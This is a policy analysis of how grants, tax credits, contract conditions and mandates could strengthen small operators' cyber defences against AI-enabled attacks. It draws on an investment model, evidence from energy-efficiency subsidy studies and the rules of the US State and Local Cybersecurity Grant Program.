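# Grants, Tax Credits, Contract Conditions and Mandates for Raising Cyber Defences Against AI-Enabled Attacks

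## Why small operators underinvest in security, and how to judge a remedy

Governments use cybersecurity subsidies, contract conditions and mandates to get organisations to protect their computer systems better than they otherwise would. A government can give an organisation money for security, lower its taxes, buy only from suppliers that meet a security standard, or require by law that organisations meet the standard. Governments have long used such policies in fields like home insulation and hospital records. Their cybersecurity programmes are newer, and evaluators have seldom compared the organisations that took part with similar ones that did not.

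The policies matter most for under-resourced operators, which are organisations that run a service others depend on but lack the money or staff to secure it. Small water utilities and rural school districts are typical, as are many small towns, some hospitals, and small firms that supply larger ones.

Recent figures on these operators come mostly from the American states that are supposed to help them. In September 2026 the association of state chief information officers and General Dynamics Information Technology, a government contractor, published a survey of the officials who run state technology. StateScoop's *States confront growing cyber gaps as critical infrastructure threats rise, report finds* (2026) reports that 65% of these officials' budgets included money to secure critical infrastructure at state agencies. Only 31% included any for local governments and special districts, and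 22% had no dedicated money at all. Mischa Beckett of General Dynamics pointed to small water facilities with four or five employees, possibly none of whom knows anything about information technology. Some of the control equipment at such sites has run for 25 or 30 years and was connected to the internet only later.

These numbers measure the help on offer and are weak evidence of what operators spend themselves. A contractor that sells technology to governments also has a reason to stress the gap. But states are worried about their own position too. Blasdell (2026) reported in *States brace for AI-driven cyber attacks* that only 22% of state chief information security officers felt confident they could protect public data, down from 48% in 2022. Unlike a state, a water district with five employees usually has no security chief.

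### What AI had changed by late 2026

An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which AI does part of the work, such as finding flaws, writing the attack code or composing deceptive messages. In September 2025, for example, a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, against technology companies. People used to search for weak points by hand. Blasdell described how an attacker can now set many software agents to the task at once.

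When a program's maker publishes a fix, called a patch, every operator that uses the program must install it. Speed matters because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Until an operator installs the patch, it is exposed to a flaw that anybody can look up.

On July 17, 2026, WordPress, the publishing software behind many small organisations' websites, released an emergency patch for a flaw that let a stranger take over a standard site with one anonymous request. Attackers were using the flaw roughly 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). A firewall can block such attacks until the operator installs the patch, but protection may arrive later for those who don't pay. According to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026), paying customers of one widely used product received protection on the day of the patch, while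 users of the free version were due to receive it on August 16, after the standard 30-day delay. The WordPress case shows how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw, but it does not prove that they used AI.

AI's role is much clearer in the case of PHP, a programming language that runs some 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP project rated each flaw 9.2 on a ten-point severity scale (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026).

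The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that one of the flaws had been partly known for two years. In 2024 a developer under contract to the foundation noticed the first signs of it while fixing a different problem found by an outside audit. Nobody could find a way to attack it. PHP's small security team drafted several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking other software, and the team could not agree which to release. Work stalled and restarted over months. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the team's decision-making and its lack of resources.

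Three teams using AI tools then found the same flaw in PHP within two weeks of each other. Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on July 30, 2026 with funding from the AI company OpenAI, and reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI's own researchers reported the same root cause that day, and Wiz, a security company owned by Google, followed on August 24. Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz used that model together with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a tool of its own. It would be rash to assume that no attacker could do the same.

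Some attackers apparently tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws before they were patched. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to October 17, four days before the fix. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

AI also makes attacks cheaper to prepare, though there is less evidence for this than for its effect on speed. Calif used no special tooling and only models that anyone can buy, so a criminal group with little money could get the same help. But Calif said its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and Whittaker thought that the difficulty of exploiting these two flaws had held most attackers back.

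For small operators, the harder part began once the fix was out. Modat's *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-109618 & CVE-2026-109619)* (2026) reports an internet scan from the day before the release, which counted about 4.4 million PHP services. Of those with a readable version number, 79% ran a branch of PHP that its maintainers no longer support. The most common branch was PHP 7.4, which lost support in 2022. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* confirms that branches 8.1 and older receive no official fix. An operator on one of these branches must move its website to a newer one, which can require a programmer to rewrite parts of the site.

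Operators on supported branches were also often behind. Modat's counts imply that about 14% of them ran the newest release, then nearly four weeks old. The scan does not separate small operators from large ones. Some suppliers privately repair old versions without changing the version number, so the true exposure was probably lower, though still very large.

Upgrading once was not enough either, because on November 19 PHP's maintainers patched seven more critical flaws, one of which resulted from an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox*, drew the general lesson for British technology suppliers that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them.

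PHP2Shell did less damage than many expected. Arghire described mass activity soon after the patches, but by October 26 attackers had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Both accounts could be true if most of the activity was probing that failed. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether defenders had overreacted. The response did disrupt some organisations, which took their sites offline before the fix was ready.

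The mild outcome offers small operators little reassurance, because it came partly from PHP's maintainers passing the fixes early to the largest web hosts. A school district that rents space from one of those hosts got protection without doing anything, but one that runs its own server did not.

### Spillovers and lack of cash

Operators spend too little on security for two separate reasons, and the right remedy depends on which is at work.

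One reason small operators underinvest is spillovers, the effects of one operator's security on others. When an attacker shuts down a water utility, its customers bear much of the loss. When an attacker takes over a school's email account, the next deceptive messages go to parents and neighbouring schools, who have reason to trust the sender. The utility and the school have no financial reason to count those losses when they set their budgets. PHP is a larger example. Whittaker called such software "massively underfunded", with large technology companies failing to pay for their share of its use.

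The other reason is lack of cash. An operator may know that a security purchase would pay for itself and still be unable to afford it. Security earns no revenue, and its benefit is avoided losses, which are hard to demonstrate to a lender or a town council.

Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built the model that economists usually start from, and it lets us put numbers on both reasons. Suppose an operator faces a chance v of a costly breach if it spends nothing more on security. A breach would cost it L dollars. It can spend z dollars on protection, and a number α (alpha) measures how much protection each dollar buys. One version of the model puts the chance of a breach after spending z at

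v / (1 + αz)

Each dollar helps, but less than the dollar before it. The operator wants the lowest total of expected loss and spending:

vL / (1 + αz) + z

One more dollar cuts the expected loss by vLα / (1 + αz)². The operator should keep spending as long as that saving exceeds a dollar and stop when the two are equal, which happens at

z = (√(vLα) − 1) / α

If v = 0.4, α = 0.0001 per dollar and L = $1 million, the expected loss with no spending is $400,000. The best amount to spend is about $53,000, which cuts the chance of a breach from 40% to 6.3%.

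If the breach also harms others, and the total damage, including the operator's, is $4 million, the same formula gives a best spending of about $116,000 and a remaining breach chance of 3.2%. The extra $63,000 would prevent about $126,000 of expected harm, so it is worth spending. But only a quarter of that benefit, about $32,000, goes to the operator, so a sensible manager will decline. Spillovers alone produce this gap, even if no one is ignorant or careless. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a University of Maryland collection, includes a similar extension of the model.

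Lack of cash adds to the problem. If the operator has only $20,000 to spend, its chance of a breach stays at 13.3%. The next dollar would save it about $4.40, so it would spend more if it had the money.

In the model, AI raises v by speeding up the discovery of flaws and making attacks cheaper. It lowers α if old controls stop less than they used to, for instance because monthly patching cannot keep up with attacks that start within hours. The table keeps the operator's own loss at $1 million and the harm to everyone at $4 million.

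| Case | v | α per dollar | Operator's best spending | Chance of breach after it | Best spending counting all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.0001 | $53,000 | 6.3% | $116,000 |
| v doubles | 0.8 | 0.0001 | $79,000 | 8.9% | $169,000 |
| α halves | 0.4 | 0.00005 | $69,000 | 8.9% | $159,000 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.00005 | $106,000 | 12.6% | $233,000 |

With both changes, the operator has to spend twice as much and is still twice as likely to suffer a breach. The gap between what it chooses and what would be best for everyone also doubles, from about $63,000 to about $126,000. So AI strengthens the case for public help even if nothing else about the operator changes.

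As α keeps falling, the operator's best spending rises to $100,000, when each dollar is a tenth as effective as at the start, and then declines. At a fortieth of the original effectiveness, the best spending is zero, because protection is such poor value that the operator does better to accept the risk. Gordon and Loeb similarly found that, for a given potential loss, a firm should not necessarily concentrate on its most vulnerable information. A subsidy for outdated controls may therefore buy very little protection, and the choice of what to subsidise can matter as much as the amount.

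The direction of the model's results is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts. Nobody knows v, α or L for an actual water district, and the figures above are illustrations. The operator in the model treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10,000, although losing $1 million could close a small organisation for good. Real operators buy protection in lumps, such as a salary or a yearly contract, rather than in any amount they like. The attacker in the model never reacts, whereas real attackers may move on to a weaker neighbour, in which case one operator's protection does some harm to another. *Investing in Cybersecurity* sets out the best-known result, a ceiling on sensible spending of about 37% of the expected loss, for two broad classes of breach functions. The ceiling is 25% with the function used here, and it can reach 100% without one of the model's conditions.

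### Four tools and what a subsidy really costs

A **grant** is money that a government gives an operator for an approved purpose. The operator must often pay a share of the project's cost, known as the match. An in-kind subsidy is similar but provides tools, services or expert hours instead of money.

A **tax credit** reduces the tax an organisation owes when it makes an approved purchase. If the credit is refundable, the government also pays it to organisations that owe no tax. A non-refundable credit is worth nothing to those organisations, which include towns and publicly owned utilities.

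Under a **procurement condition**, only suppliers that meet a security standard may win a government contract. This requirement puts pressure only on firms that want the government's business.

A **mandate** is a legal duty to meet a security standard, backed by penalties.

Most programmes of any type pay for or require baseline controls, which are basic protections such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), prompt patching, backups and monitoring. The types differ in which cause of underinvestment they address. A mandate forces an operator to act on harm to others that it would otherwise ignore, but it supplies no cash. In the worked example, an operator with $20,000 cannot meet a duty to spend $116,000. Grants supply cash and lower the price of protection, but governments may pay for things that would have happened anyway.

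Three concepts help in judging how well a programme avoids that problem. *Uptake* is the share of eligible operators that take part. A *free rider* is a subsidy recipient who would have made the same purchase without the subsidy. *Crowding out* occurs when a government cuts its own spending on something because a grant now pays for it.

Free riders raise the real price of a programme. Suppose a government gives 100 operators $25,000 each for a security upgrade, and 40 of them would have bought the upgrade regardless. The government has spent $2.5 million and caused 60 upgrades. Each additional upgrade, meaning one that happened because of the programme, has cost it about $41,700. In general:

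cost per additional upgrade = subsidy ÷ (1 − share of free riders)

Under this formula, a smaller subsidy can cost more per additional upgrade. A subsidy of $10,000 with 80% free riders costs $50,000 per additional upgrade, more than the $25,000 subsidy with 40% free riders. This can happen because a small subsidy may not persuade anyone who was not already about to buy.

The programme's total effect also depends on uptake. If those 100 recipients came from 2,000 eligible operators, uptake was 5%, and the programme caused upgrades at 3% of the operators it was meant for. The two measures can also conflict, because the operators with the staff to fill in an application are often the ones that would have bought the upgrade anyway, while a water district with five employees may never hear of the grant.

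The worked example shows crowding out. Suppose the government pays 75 cents of every dollar spent on security. The operator then pays a quarter of the cost and would suffer a quarter of the harm, so it is in its own interest to raise total spending to $116,000, the best level for everyone. But the government pays about $87,000 to raise spending by $63,000, because the operator's own contribution falls from $53,000 to $29,000. If the operator is a town, that fall is crowding out, and the town can spend the $24,000 it saves on something else, such as roads. Grant rules often forbid this, but compliance is hard to check because an auditor would have to know what the town would have spent without the grant.

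Free riders are hard to count for the same reason. No one can observe what a recipient would have done without the money, and asking recipients is unreliable. An evaluator needs a comparison group of similar operators that did not get the subsidy. Comparing participants with whoever stayed out is misleading because of the selection effect, a difference between the two groups that comes from who chose to take part, not from the programme. For example, a town that applies for a security grant probably has somebody on its staff who cares about security. Researchers have built proper comparison groups for home energy-efficiency subsidies, which is why the evidence on those subsidies matters so much in judging the cybersecurity programmes.

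### What counts as better security

Suppose that a programme has reached the right operators and caused real upgrades. Whether anyone is safer is still an open question, and the possible answers form a ladder:

1. Money spent. Any finance office can report this, and it says nothing about protection.
2. Controls in place. The operator has multi-factor authentication or tested backups. Evidence usually comes from the operator's own answers to a questionnaire, sometimes from an inspector.
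3. Open weaknesses. An outsider tests the operator's systems and counts the flaws that an attacker could use.
4. Incidents. Attackers got in, or did not.
5. Losses. This is the cost of those incidents in money, interrupted service or stolen records.

The higher rungs are closer to what a government wants, but they are harder to measure. Most programmes report the lowest two. A programme can do well on those and fail on the higher ones, for instance if an operator buys a monitoring service and nobody reads the alerts.

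The third rung is the most useful for evaluation, as the PHP episode shows. Censys scans the internet continuously and, without needing the operator's cooperation, records when a service that was running an affected version first appears with a fixed one. An evaluator could therefore follow grant recipients and a comparison group in the same way, before and after the money arrived. Scans from outside do miss a good deal, such as reused passwords and backups that have never worked.

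Raw incident counts can make a successful security programme look like a failure. Operators underreport breaches, partly because admitting to one invites embarrassment and lawsuits, and many don't know that someone has broken in. Better monitoring reveals more of these intrusions. Suppose a group of towns suffers ten intrusions a year and notices two. A grant pays for monitoring and other controls, after which the towns suffer six intrusions and notice five. Intrusions have fallen by 40%, but the official count has more than doubled.

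Serious incidents are also too rare for small programmes to learn much from them. In the earlier example, spending the larger amount cuts an operator's chance of a breach from 6.3% to 3.2%. Halving the risk is an excellent result, but among 100 such operators it means about three breaches a year instead of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, an evaluator would need around 700 operators in the programme and another 700 outside it. A reduction in losses is even harder to detect, because a few very large losses make up much of the total.

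## Home energy-efficiency subsidies: what careful measurement found

Insulating a house and securing a water utility's computers both require the owner to pay now to prevent something later, such as a high heating bill or a break-in. Engineers have calculated for decades that many home energy upgrades would pay for themselves, yet most households never make them. Economists call this the energy-efficiency gap. They usually explain it by saying that people lack information or credit, have other things on their minds, or would be paying for work that benefits someone else, as a landlord might. These explanations also fit small operators' security.

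Governments have tried to close the energy gap with free upgrades, rebates, tax credits and free advice, much the same tools they now use for cybersecurity. Economists have tested several of the energy programmes against comparison groups, using meter readings of how much energy people used afterwards. The results are a useful guide to how people respond when a government pays for a benefit they cannot see.

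### A free upgrade that few households took

The Weatherization Assistance Program is the largest home energy-efficiency programme in the United States. The federal government pays local agencies to insulate and repair low-income homes at no charge to the occupants. In Michigan the average home received about $5,150 of work, usually attic insulation and draught-sealing. A third of homes also received a new furnace.

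Few eligible households apply. To test whether ignorance and paperwork were the reason, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), in *Are the Non-Monetary Costs of Energy Efficiency Investments Large?*, ran an experiment with more than 30,000 Michigan households that appeared to qualify. They randomly chose about a quarter for an unusually strong push to apply and left the rest to find the programme themselves. Field staff, many from the same neighbourhoods, made almost 7,000 home visits. The team made 23,500 automated calls and distributed more than 15,000 door hangers and postcards. It reached every chosen household in some way and spoke in person with almost two-thirds.

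The application required utility bills, proof of earnings, social security details and the deeds to the home. Over about 9,000 phone calls and 2,700 further visits, the staff then helped people fill in forms and collect documents, and sometimes drove applicants to the agency's office.

After the campaign, 15% of the encouraged households applied and just under 6% had their homes weatherized. Among households that were not encouraged, 2% applied and fewer than 1% had the work done. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2018), a fuller account of the experiment, puts the cost of the campaign at about $1,050 per weatherized home, more than a fifth of the cost of the installed measures. A second campaign might be cheaper, since the team was learning as it went, but the figure excludes the researchers' own time.

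The weatherization was free, so price cannot explain the refusals. The remaining possible explanations are the effort of applying, the nuisance of having builders in the house, and doubt that the offer was real or worth much. Only about 40% of applications led to a weatherized home, with or without the campaign's help. Some applicants never finished the paperwork or turned out not to qualify, others missed the energy inspection, and the wait could exceed a year.

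A government that offers free security tools by email and a web page gives operators about as little encouragement as the researchers gave the households they left alone. If it wants more than a few operators to respond, it will probably need to budget for recruitment, and even an expensive campaign may bring in only a small minority.

Help with the forms also changed who took part. Weatherized households in the encouraged group had an average income of about $19,800, against $17,000 in the other group, and 38% of them reported an elderly resident, against 28%. Projected energy savings for their homes were about 13% lower. Some economists defend tedious applications because the effort deters people who would benefit little. But it was also deterring elderly people, whom the programme is supposed to prioritise. The argument seems even weaker for security grants, because a water district with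 no technical staff will struggle most with the form and is likely to have some of the worst defences.

### Rebates for purchases already on the way

Uptake was not a problem in Mexico, where a government programme helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners between 2009 and 2012. The problem was free riders, households that would have replaced their appliances without the subsidy. In *A credible approach for measuring inframarginal participation in energy efficiency programs*, Boomhower and Davis (2014) estimated their number without an experiment, using the eligibility thresholds at which the subsidy changed. Households just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical except in the subsidy they are offered, so a jump in participation there can be attributed to the subsidy. Comparing the two groups removes most of the selection effect.

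Larger subsidies attracted more households, but most participants would have taken part for much less, and about half would have bought the efficient appliance with no subsidy. Boomhower and Davis concluded that the larger subsidies were almost certainly not cost-effective.

Suppose, for example, that a $100 subsidy attracts 80 households and a $200 subsidy attracts 90. The total rises from $8,000 to $18,000, so the ten extra households cost $1,000 each. Most of the added money goes to the 80 households that would have accepted $100. A very small subsidy can also be poor value, so the best amount depends on how many buyers are close to changing their minds. Officials could estimate that for security grants with the same method, wherever a population limit or minimum application score decides who gets money and enough operators fall near the cutoff.

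The United States ran a similar scheme under its 2009 economic stimulus, which gave state governments $300 million for rebates on appliances with the Energy Star label. The federal government awards this label to models that beat the legal minimum efficiency by a set margin. Each state chose its own rebate, rules and dates. *Consumers' Response to State Energy Efficient Appliance Rebate Programs* (Houde and Aldy, 2017) used sales records for 2008 to 2012 from a large retailer with shops in every state. Because the programmes opened at different times, the study could compare a state's sales during its rebate weeks with its sales in other weeks and with sales in other states.

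By one estimate, about 70% of the people who claimed a rebate were free riders, and another 15% to 20% would have bought an efficient model anyway and only changed the date by a few weeks. A $100 rebate raised refrigerator sales by 14% in the first week of a programme, but sales had run 2% to 4% below normal for up to nine weeks before, as buyers waited for the rebate.

The table shows the cost of each additional upgrade, based on Houde and Aldy's estimates. The first figure counts only the subsidies paid to free riders as wasted, and the second also counts those paid to people who only changed the date of their upgrade.

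| Appliance | Average rebate | Free riders | Cost per additional upgrade | Free riders and date-shifters | Cost per additional upgrade, stricter count | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator | $128 | 71.5% | $449 | 92.0% | $1,600 | $1,112 |
| Clothes washer | $107 | 69.3% | $349 | 90.5% | $1,126 | $698 |
| Dishwasher | $84 | 70.6% | $286 | 85.9% | $596 | $543 |

By the stricter count, the government spent more on each additional efficient appliance than its retail price. The figures are rough because the rebates are national averages and the free-rider shares come from one retailer in 13 states. When nearly everyone is a free rider, a small error in the share greatly changes the estimated cost per additional appliance. If the refrigerator share were 85% instead of 92%, that cost would drop to about $850.

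The rebates were likely to attract free riders, because in the first half of 2009 Energy Star models already made up 46% of refrigerator sales, 53% of clothes washer sales and 75% of dishwasher sales. Security grants for baseline controls carry the same risk. If three-quarters of eligible operators are already buying multi-factor authentication, a grant for it will mostly go to operators who would have bought it anyway.

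In some states, people reserved every rebate on the first day. This demand made the programmes look successful and concealed the problem, since people who were already about to buy a dishwasher would also be expected to claim a rebate.

The label also weakened the rebates, because Energy Star's limits are looser for larger appliances and many recipients moved up to bigger or fancier models. Refrigerators sold during the rebate period used on average about 2 kilowatt-hours a year less than they would have without the rebates, a negligible amount. Counting the free riders, Houde and Aldy put the government's cost at $1.10 for each kilowatt-hour saved by refrigerators, $0.46 for dishwashers and $0.21 for clothes washers, compared with an average of about $0.06 for energy-saving programmes run by electricity companies. A rebate tied to a label pays for whatever the label measures, and a subsidy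 tied to a security certificate can have the same weakness if some organisations can earn the certificate more easily without becoming safer.

A consulting firm evaluating the rebates for the Department of Energy produced a much more favourable estimate, that each refrigerator rebate saved 116 kilowatt-hours a year. Houde and Aldy could not reproduce that number even by assuming that there were no free riders and that every buyer had replaced an old refrigerator five years early. The consultants' published report did not explain their method in detail. The agencies that run security grants usually evaluate the grants themselves or hire contractors to do it, so without a comparison group their estimates could be similarly far off.

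A tax credit works like a rebate that arrives with the tax return, and buyers can time their purchases around either. Houde and Aldy cite earlier research showing that buyers of the Toyota Prius, a hybrid car, shifted their purchases to collect the largest tax benefit. Income matters more for tax credits than for rebates. Michigan households that found the free weatherization programme on their own averaged two people and $17,000 a year. American households like these typically owe little or no federal income tax, so a non-refundable credit would have been worth almost nothing to them. Such credits favour households that owe tax and can pay the full price up front, many of which could have afforded the upgrade anyway. Publicly owned utilities also get less from credits because they owe little or no income tax, and even taxpaying firms may ignore them, as most did with Maryland's credit for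 security purchases.

### Free advice, and the weight of the first bill

The households above were offered money or equipment, but the US Department of Energy has also offered manufacturers free advice since 1976. Teams of engineering students and professors visit factories and recommend changes such as better lighting or more efficient motors. The factories have fewer than 500 employees and no in-house expert to do this work. Each visit cost the government about $7,000 in the early 2000s. These factories resemble small operators more than households do, and the service is much like a free security assessment.

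Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, analysed 38,920 recommendations that the teams made to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. The average project would have cost $7,400 and saved $5,600 a year. Plants carried out 53% of the recommendations. The 47% they turned down would together have cost an estimated $186 million and saved $117 million a year, paying for themselves in about 19 months.

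Even the 53% is probably a little high. The teams phoned the factories six to nine months after the visit and counted a project as done if the manager said it would definitely be done within a year. Some plants installed only part of what the team had recommended. There was also no control group, so Anderson and Newell could not tell how many projects the factories would have carried out without the visit.

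They could, however, compare the projects that a single factory accepted with those it refused, which separates the effects of a project's features from differences between firms. A 10% higher upfront cost lowered the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while 10% higher annual savings raised it by only about 0.6 points. Upfront cost therefore had a roughly 40% larger effect than savings. The typical plant also required a project to pay for itself in little more than a year, which implies a required return of 70% to 80% a year on equipment that lasts ten years.

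The factories' reasons for refusing were vague. The most common, at 27%, was that the plant was still considering the project. About 7% each cited the initial expense, a lack of staff and a lack of cash. Projects above about $10,000 often had to go through a formal capital budget, where senior managers examined them more closely. Managers may also have had good reasons that the engineers' calculations left out, such as the risk of halting production. Some may have distrusted the projected savings, and household meter data suggests that this distrust was reasonable.

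Anderson and Newell concluded that subsidies for equipment may work somewhat better than higher energy prices. The nearest security equivalent of a higher energy price is a heavier penalty after a breach, and a manager who discounts future savings so steeply may discount future penalties too. The operator that would sensibly spend $53,000 to protect itself against a $1 million loss would spend only about $43,000 if it gave a dollar of cost 40% more weight than a dollar of avoided loss, and its chance of a breach would rise from 6.3% to 7.5%. A grant directly reduces the cost that such a manager weighs most heavily.

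### What the meters showed

A subsidy that reaches the right people and causes real upgrades can also fail if the upgrades do less than their designers promised. The Michigan researchers tested this with utility records for 28,888 of the households in their experiment.

To avoid the selection effect, they compared the whole encouraged group with the whole control group, including households that didn't take part, and scaled up the difference. For example, if the campaign brings an extra 5% of households into the programme and average energy use in the encouraged group falls by 1%, those extra households must have cut their use by about 20% on average. They found a saving of roughly that size.

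A 20% cut in a heating bill is worthwhile, but the programme had projected far more. The households persuaded by the campaign saved about 17 million British thermal units (a standard measure of heat) a year, about 30% of the projected 56 million. That saved them $232 a year instead of $653. Agencies were supposed to install only measures that would pay for themselves, and the projections implied an annual return of about 12% over 16 years. The actual return on an average cost of $4,585 was -2.3%. Fowlie and colleagues put the return to society at -7.8%, after adding the value of reduced pollution and counting energy at wholesale prices because most of a utility's fixed costs remain when households use less.

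Few families buy such work with their own money, perhaps because at these returns it is often a bad investment. That doesn't explain why so many turned it down when it was free, since participants still gained $232 a year.

The researchers also used a method common among evaluators who have no experiment. They compared applicants who received weatherization with applicants who did not, adjusting for differences such as income and family size. This method gave savings of only 8% to 10%, half the experimental figure. The researchers suspected errors in the agencies' records of who had received the work, but could not fully explain the gap. A security evaluation that compares grant winners with unsuccessful applicants could be wrong by as much, in either direction.

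Other programmes fell short by about as much. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) used billing records for every residential electricity customer in Mexico and found that new refrigerators cut household consumption by 8%, about a quarter of the forecast. New air conditioners increased it, probably because people ran them more. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2017) studied two Wisconsin retrofit programmes open to households of all incomes. Fowlie and colleagues report that gas savings there were 29% of what the engineering model predicted.

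Extra heating does not explain the Michigan shortfall. Surveyors visited homes on cold days and found that weatherized households set their thermostats about 0.6 degrees Fahrenheit lower than other households. Their rooms were about 0.65 degrees warmer, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Agencies did not pay inflated prices either. For three of four common measures, they paid less than the Wisconsin programmes did.

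Poor workmanship is harder to rule out. The stimulus raised the programme's budget from $450 million a year to almost $5 billion for 2011 and 2012, and agencies had to find contractors quickly. Fowlie and colleagues found no relationship between a contractor's experience with the programme and how close homes came to their projected savings. But their measure of experience was imperfect, and an experienced contractor may still do careless work.

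They thought the most likely cause was the computer model that agencies used to choose the work. It overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%, so it would also have overestimated how much insulation could save. Sellers of security products are similarly tempted to overstate how likely an unprotected customer is to suffer a breach.

A large health benefit from the programme is hard to believe because the surveyors found that rooms were barely warmer. Supporters can argue that the programme does more than lower bills, and a Department of Energy evaluation valued the reduced risk of death from dangerously hot or cold homes at nearly $5,000 for the typical retrofit. Fowlie and colleagues traced that figure to a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because of the temperature at home, combined with a chain of assumptions. The figure also left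 out the harm from increases in radon and formaldehyde, two indoor pollutants, which evaluators had found after the work.

Fowlie and colleagues noted that contracts for this work carry no penalty when savings fail to appear. Paying for results could address this, but a California programme that paid households for using less electricity than the year before had mixed results. A family that travelled more that year could collect the rebate without conserving anything. Ito (2015), in *Asymmetric Incentives in Subsidies*, used the programme's eligibility rules to construct a comparison group and found that inland households cut their use but coastal households did not. According to E&E News' *Calif. program subsidized more efficient energy use for both rich and poor*, each kilowatt-hour saved cost 94.5 cents on the coast and 2.5 cents inland, and Ito thought that targeting lower-income customers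 could make such programmes cheaper.

The same design would be dangerous in security. A town paid for reporting no intrusions would collect the money in most years whatever it did, and would collect it more often if it didn't look for them. Paying towns to reduce the number of open weaknesses an outside tester finds would be safer, because that number depends much less on luck and on what the town reports.

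### How far the results apply to security

In Michigan, monthly gas and electricity records were enough to distinguish a 20% saving from the much larger one that the model had projected. Security products are harder to evaluate because no meter records failed attacks, and detecting even a halving of breach risk could take some 1,400 operators. If a product gave 30% of the protection per dollar that its seller projected, the operator that spent $53,000 expecting a 6.3% chance of a breach would face a chance of about 15%. The purchase would still be worth making, since that is far below the 40% chance it started with, but the shortfall could go unnoticed for years while the product stayed on a government's approved list.

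Unlike insulation, a security control can also lose value as soon as attackers find a way around it, and AI may shorten that time. Energy savings in the weatherized Michigan homes stayed about the same for as long as researchers tracked them, and engineers expect attic insulation to last 20 years. The gap between projected and realised protection could therefore grow after a security evaluation ends, so old results deserve less trust in security than in insulation.

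Timing also matters more for cyber defence than for appliances. Appliance buyers who waited for a rebate only kept an old refrigerator for a few more weeks. An operator that postpones a security purchase until a grant opens stays exposed, and could suffer real harm in the months between a programme's announcement and its payments. Governments can limit this by letting grants cover purchases made after the announcement, though that will pay some operators for purchases they had already decided to make.

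Taking part in a subsidy programme is probably more work for a town government than for a household. A family can simply accept free insulation, but a town may need a council vote, a place in next year's budget and a formal purchasing process. A subsidy may also replace money a town would have spent anyway, which is hardly a risk with a family that had never planned to insulate. Recruitment should be easier, however, because a state already knows which water utilities it has, and there are far fewer of them than the 34,000 homes in the Michigan sample. Spending even several thousand dollars to sign up each utility could be reasonable when thousands of people depend on it.

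The factories are the closest parallel to the organisations that security grants would reach. They were small and had no expert on staff, and their managers gave more weight to upfront costs than to later savings. A security grant that requires matching funds would also make managers like these pay upfront.

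## Grants to local governments: the US state and local programme, with France as a comparison

The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, the main American security grant for small public bodies, requires matching funds, and the required share rose every year. Congress created the programme in the infrastructure law of November 2021 and authorised $1 billion over four years. Within the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) handles the money, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reviews the plans and projects.

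### How the money reaches a town

States apply for the grants, since towns cannot apply to Washington directly, and each state receives an amount that depends on a formula. *DHS Implemented a Grant Program* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the rules. Each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico get at least 1% of a year's money, so Wyoming has the same minimum as California. Four smaller territories get at least 0.25% each. These minimums add up to 53% of the total, and the law divides the rest by total and rural population. Congress also told CISA to study a formula based on risk. The study was due in September 2024, but CISA had not delivered it when GAO reported in April 2025.

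The state must pass at least 80% of its grant to local governments within 45 days. GAO describes the share reserved for rural areas as 25% of that 80%, while the renewal bill the House passed in 2025 sets it at 25% of the whole grant. On a $1 million award, the difference is $50,000.

Before it can spend much, a state must set up a planning committee and write a cybersecurity plan with 16 required elements, such as how it will monitor network traffic, keep looking for weaknesses and include rural areas. From the second year, CISA also required projects to work towards baseline controls. Recipients must adopt multi-factor authentication, stop using default passwords, be able to restore their systems after an attack, and retire internet-facing software that its maker no longer supports. The last requirement would cover the many servers that were still running PHP 7.4 when PHP2Shell appeared.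 But recipients have until the end of a four-year award to start on these measures.

The table shows how the match grew as the money first rose and then fell away.

| Fiscal year | Money authorised | Minimum per state | Match | Local share of a $50,000 project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $200 million | $2 million | 10% | $5,000 |
| 2023 | $400 million | $4 million | 20% | $10,000 |
| 2024 | $300 million | $3 million | 30% | $15,000 |
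| 2025 | $100 million | $1 million | 40% | $20,000 |

The operator described earlier has only $20,000 to spend, but $116,000 of protection would be best once harm to others counts. It could afford a 10% match on that project ($11,600), but a 20% match ($23,200) would slightly exceed its budget and a 40% match ($46,400) would be more than double it. In the model, an operator with plenty of cash would still raise its total spending from $53,000 to $90,000 with a 40% match. The rising match therefore did the most harm to the operators that the programme most needed to reach.

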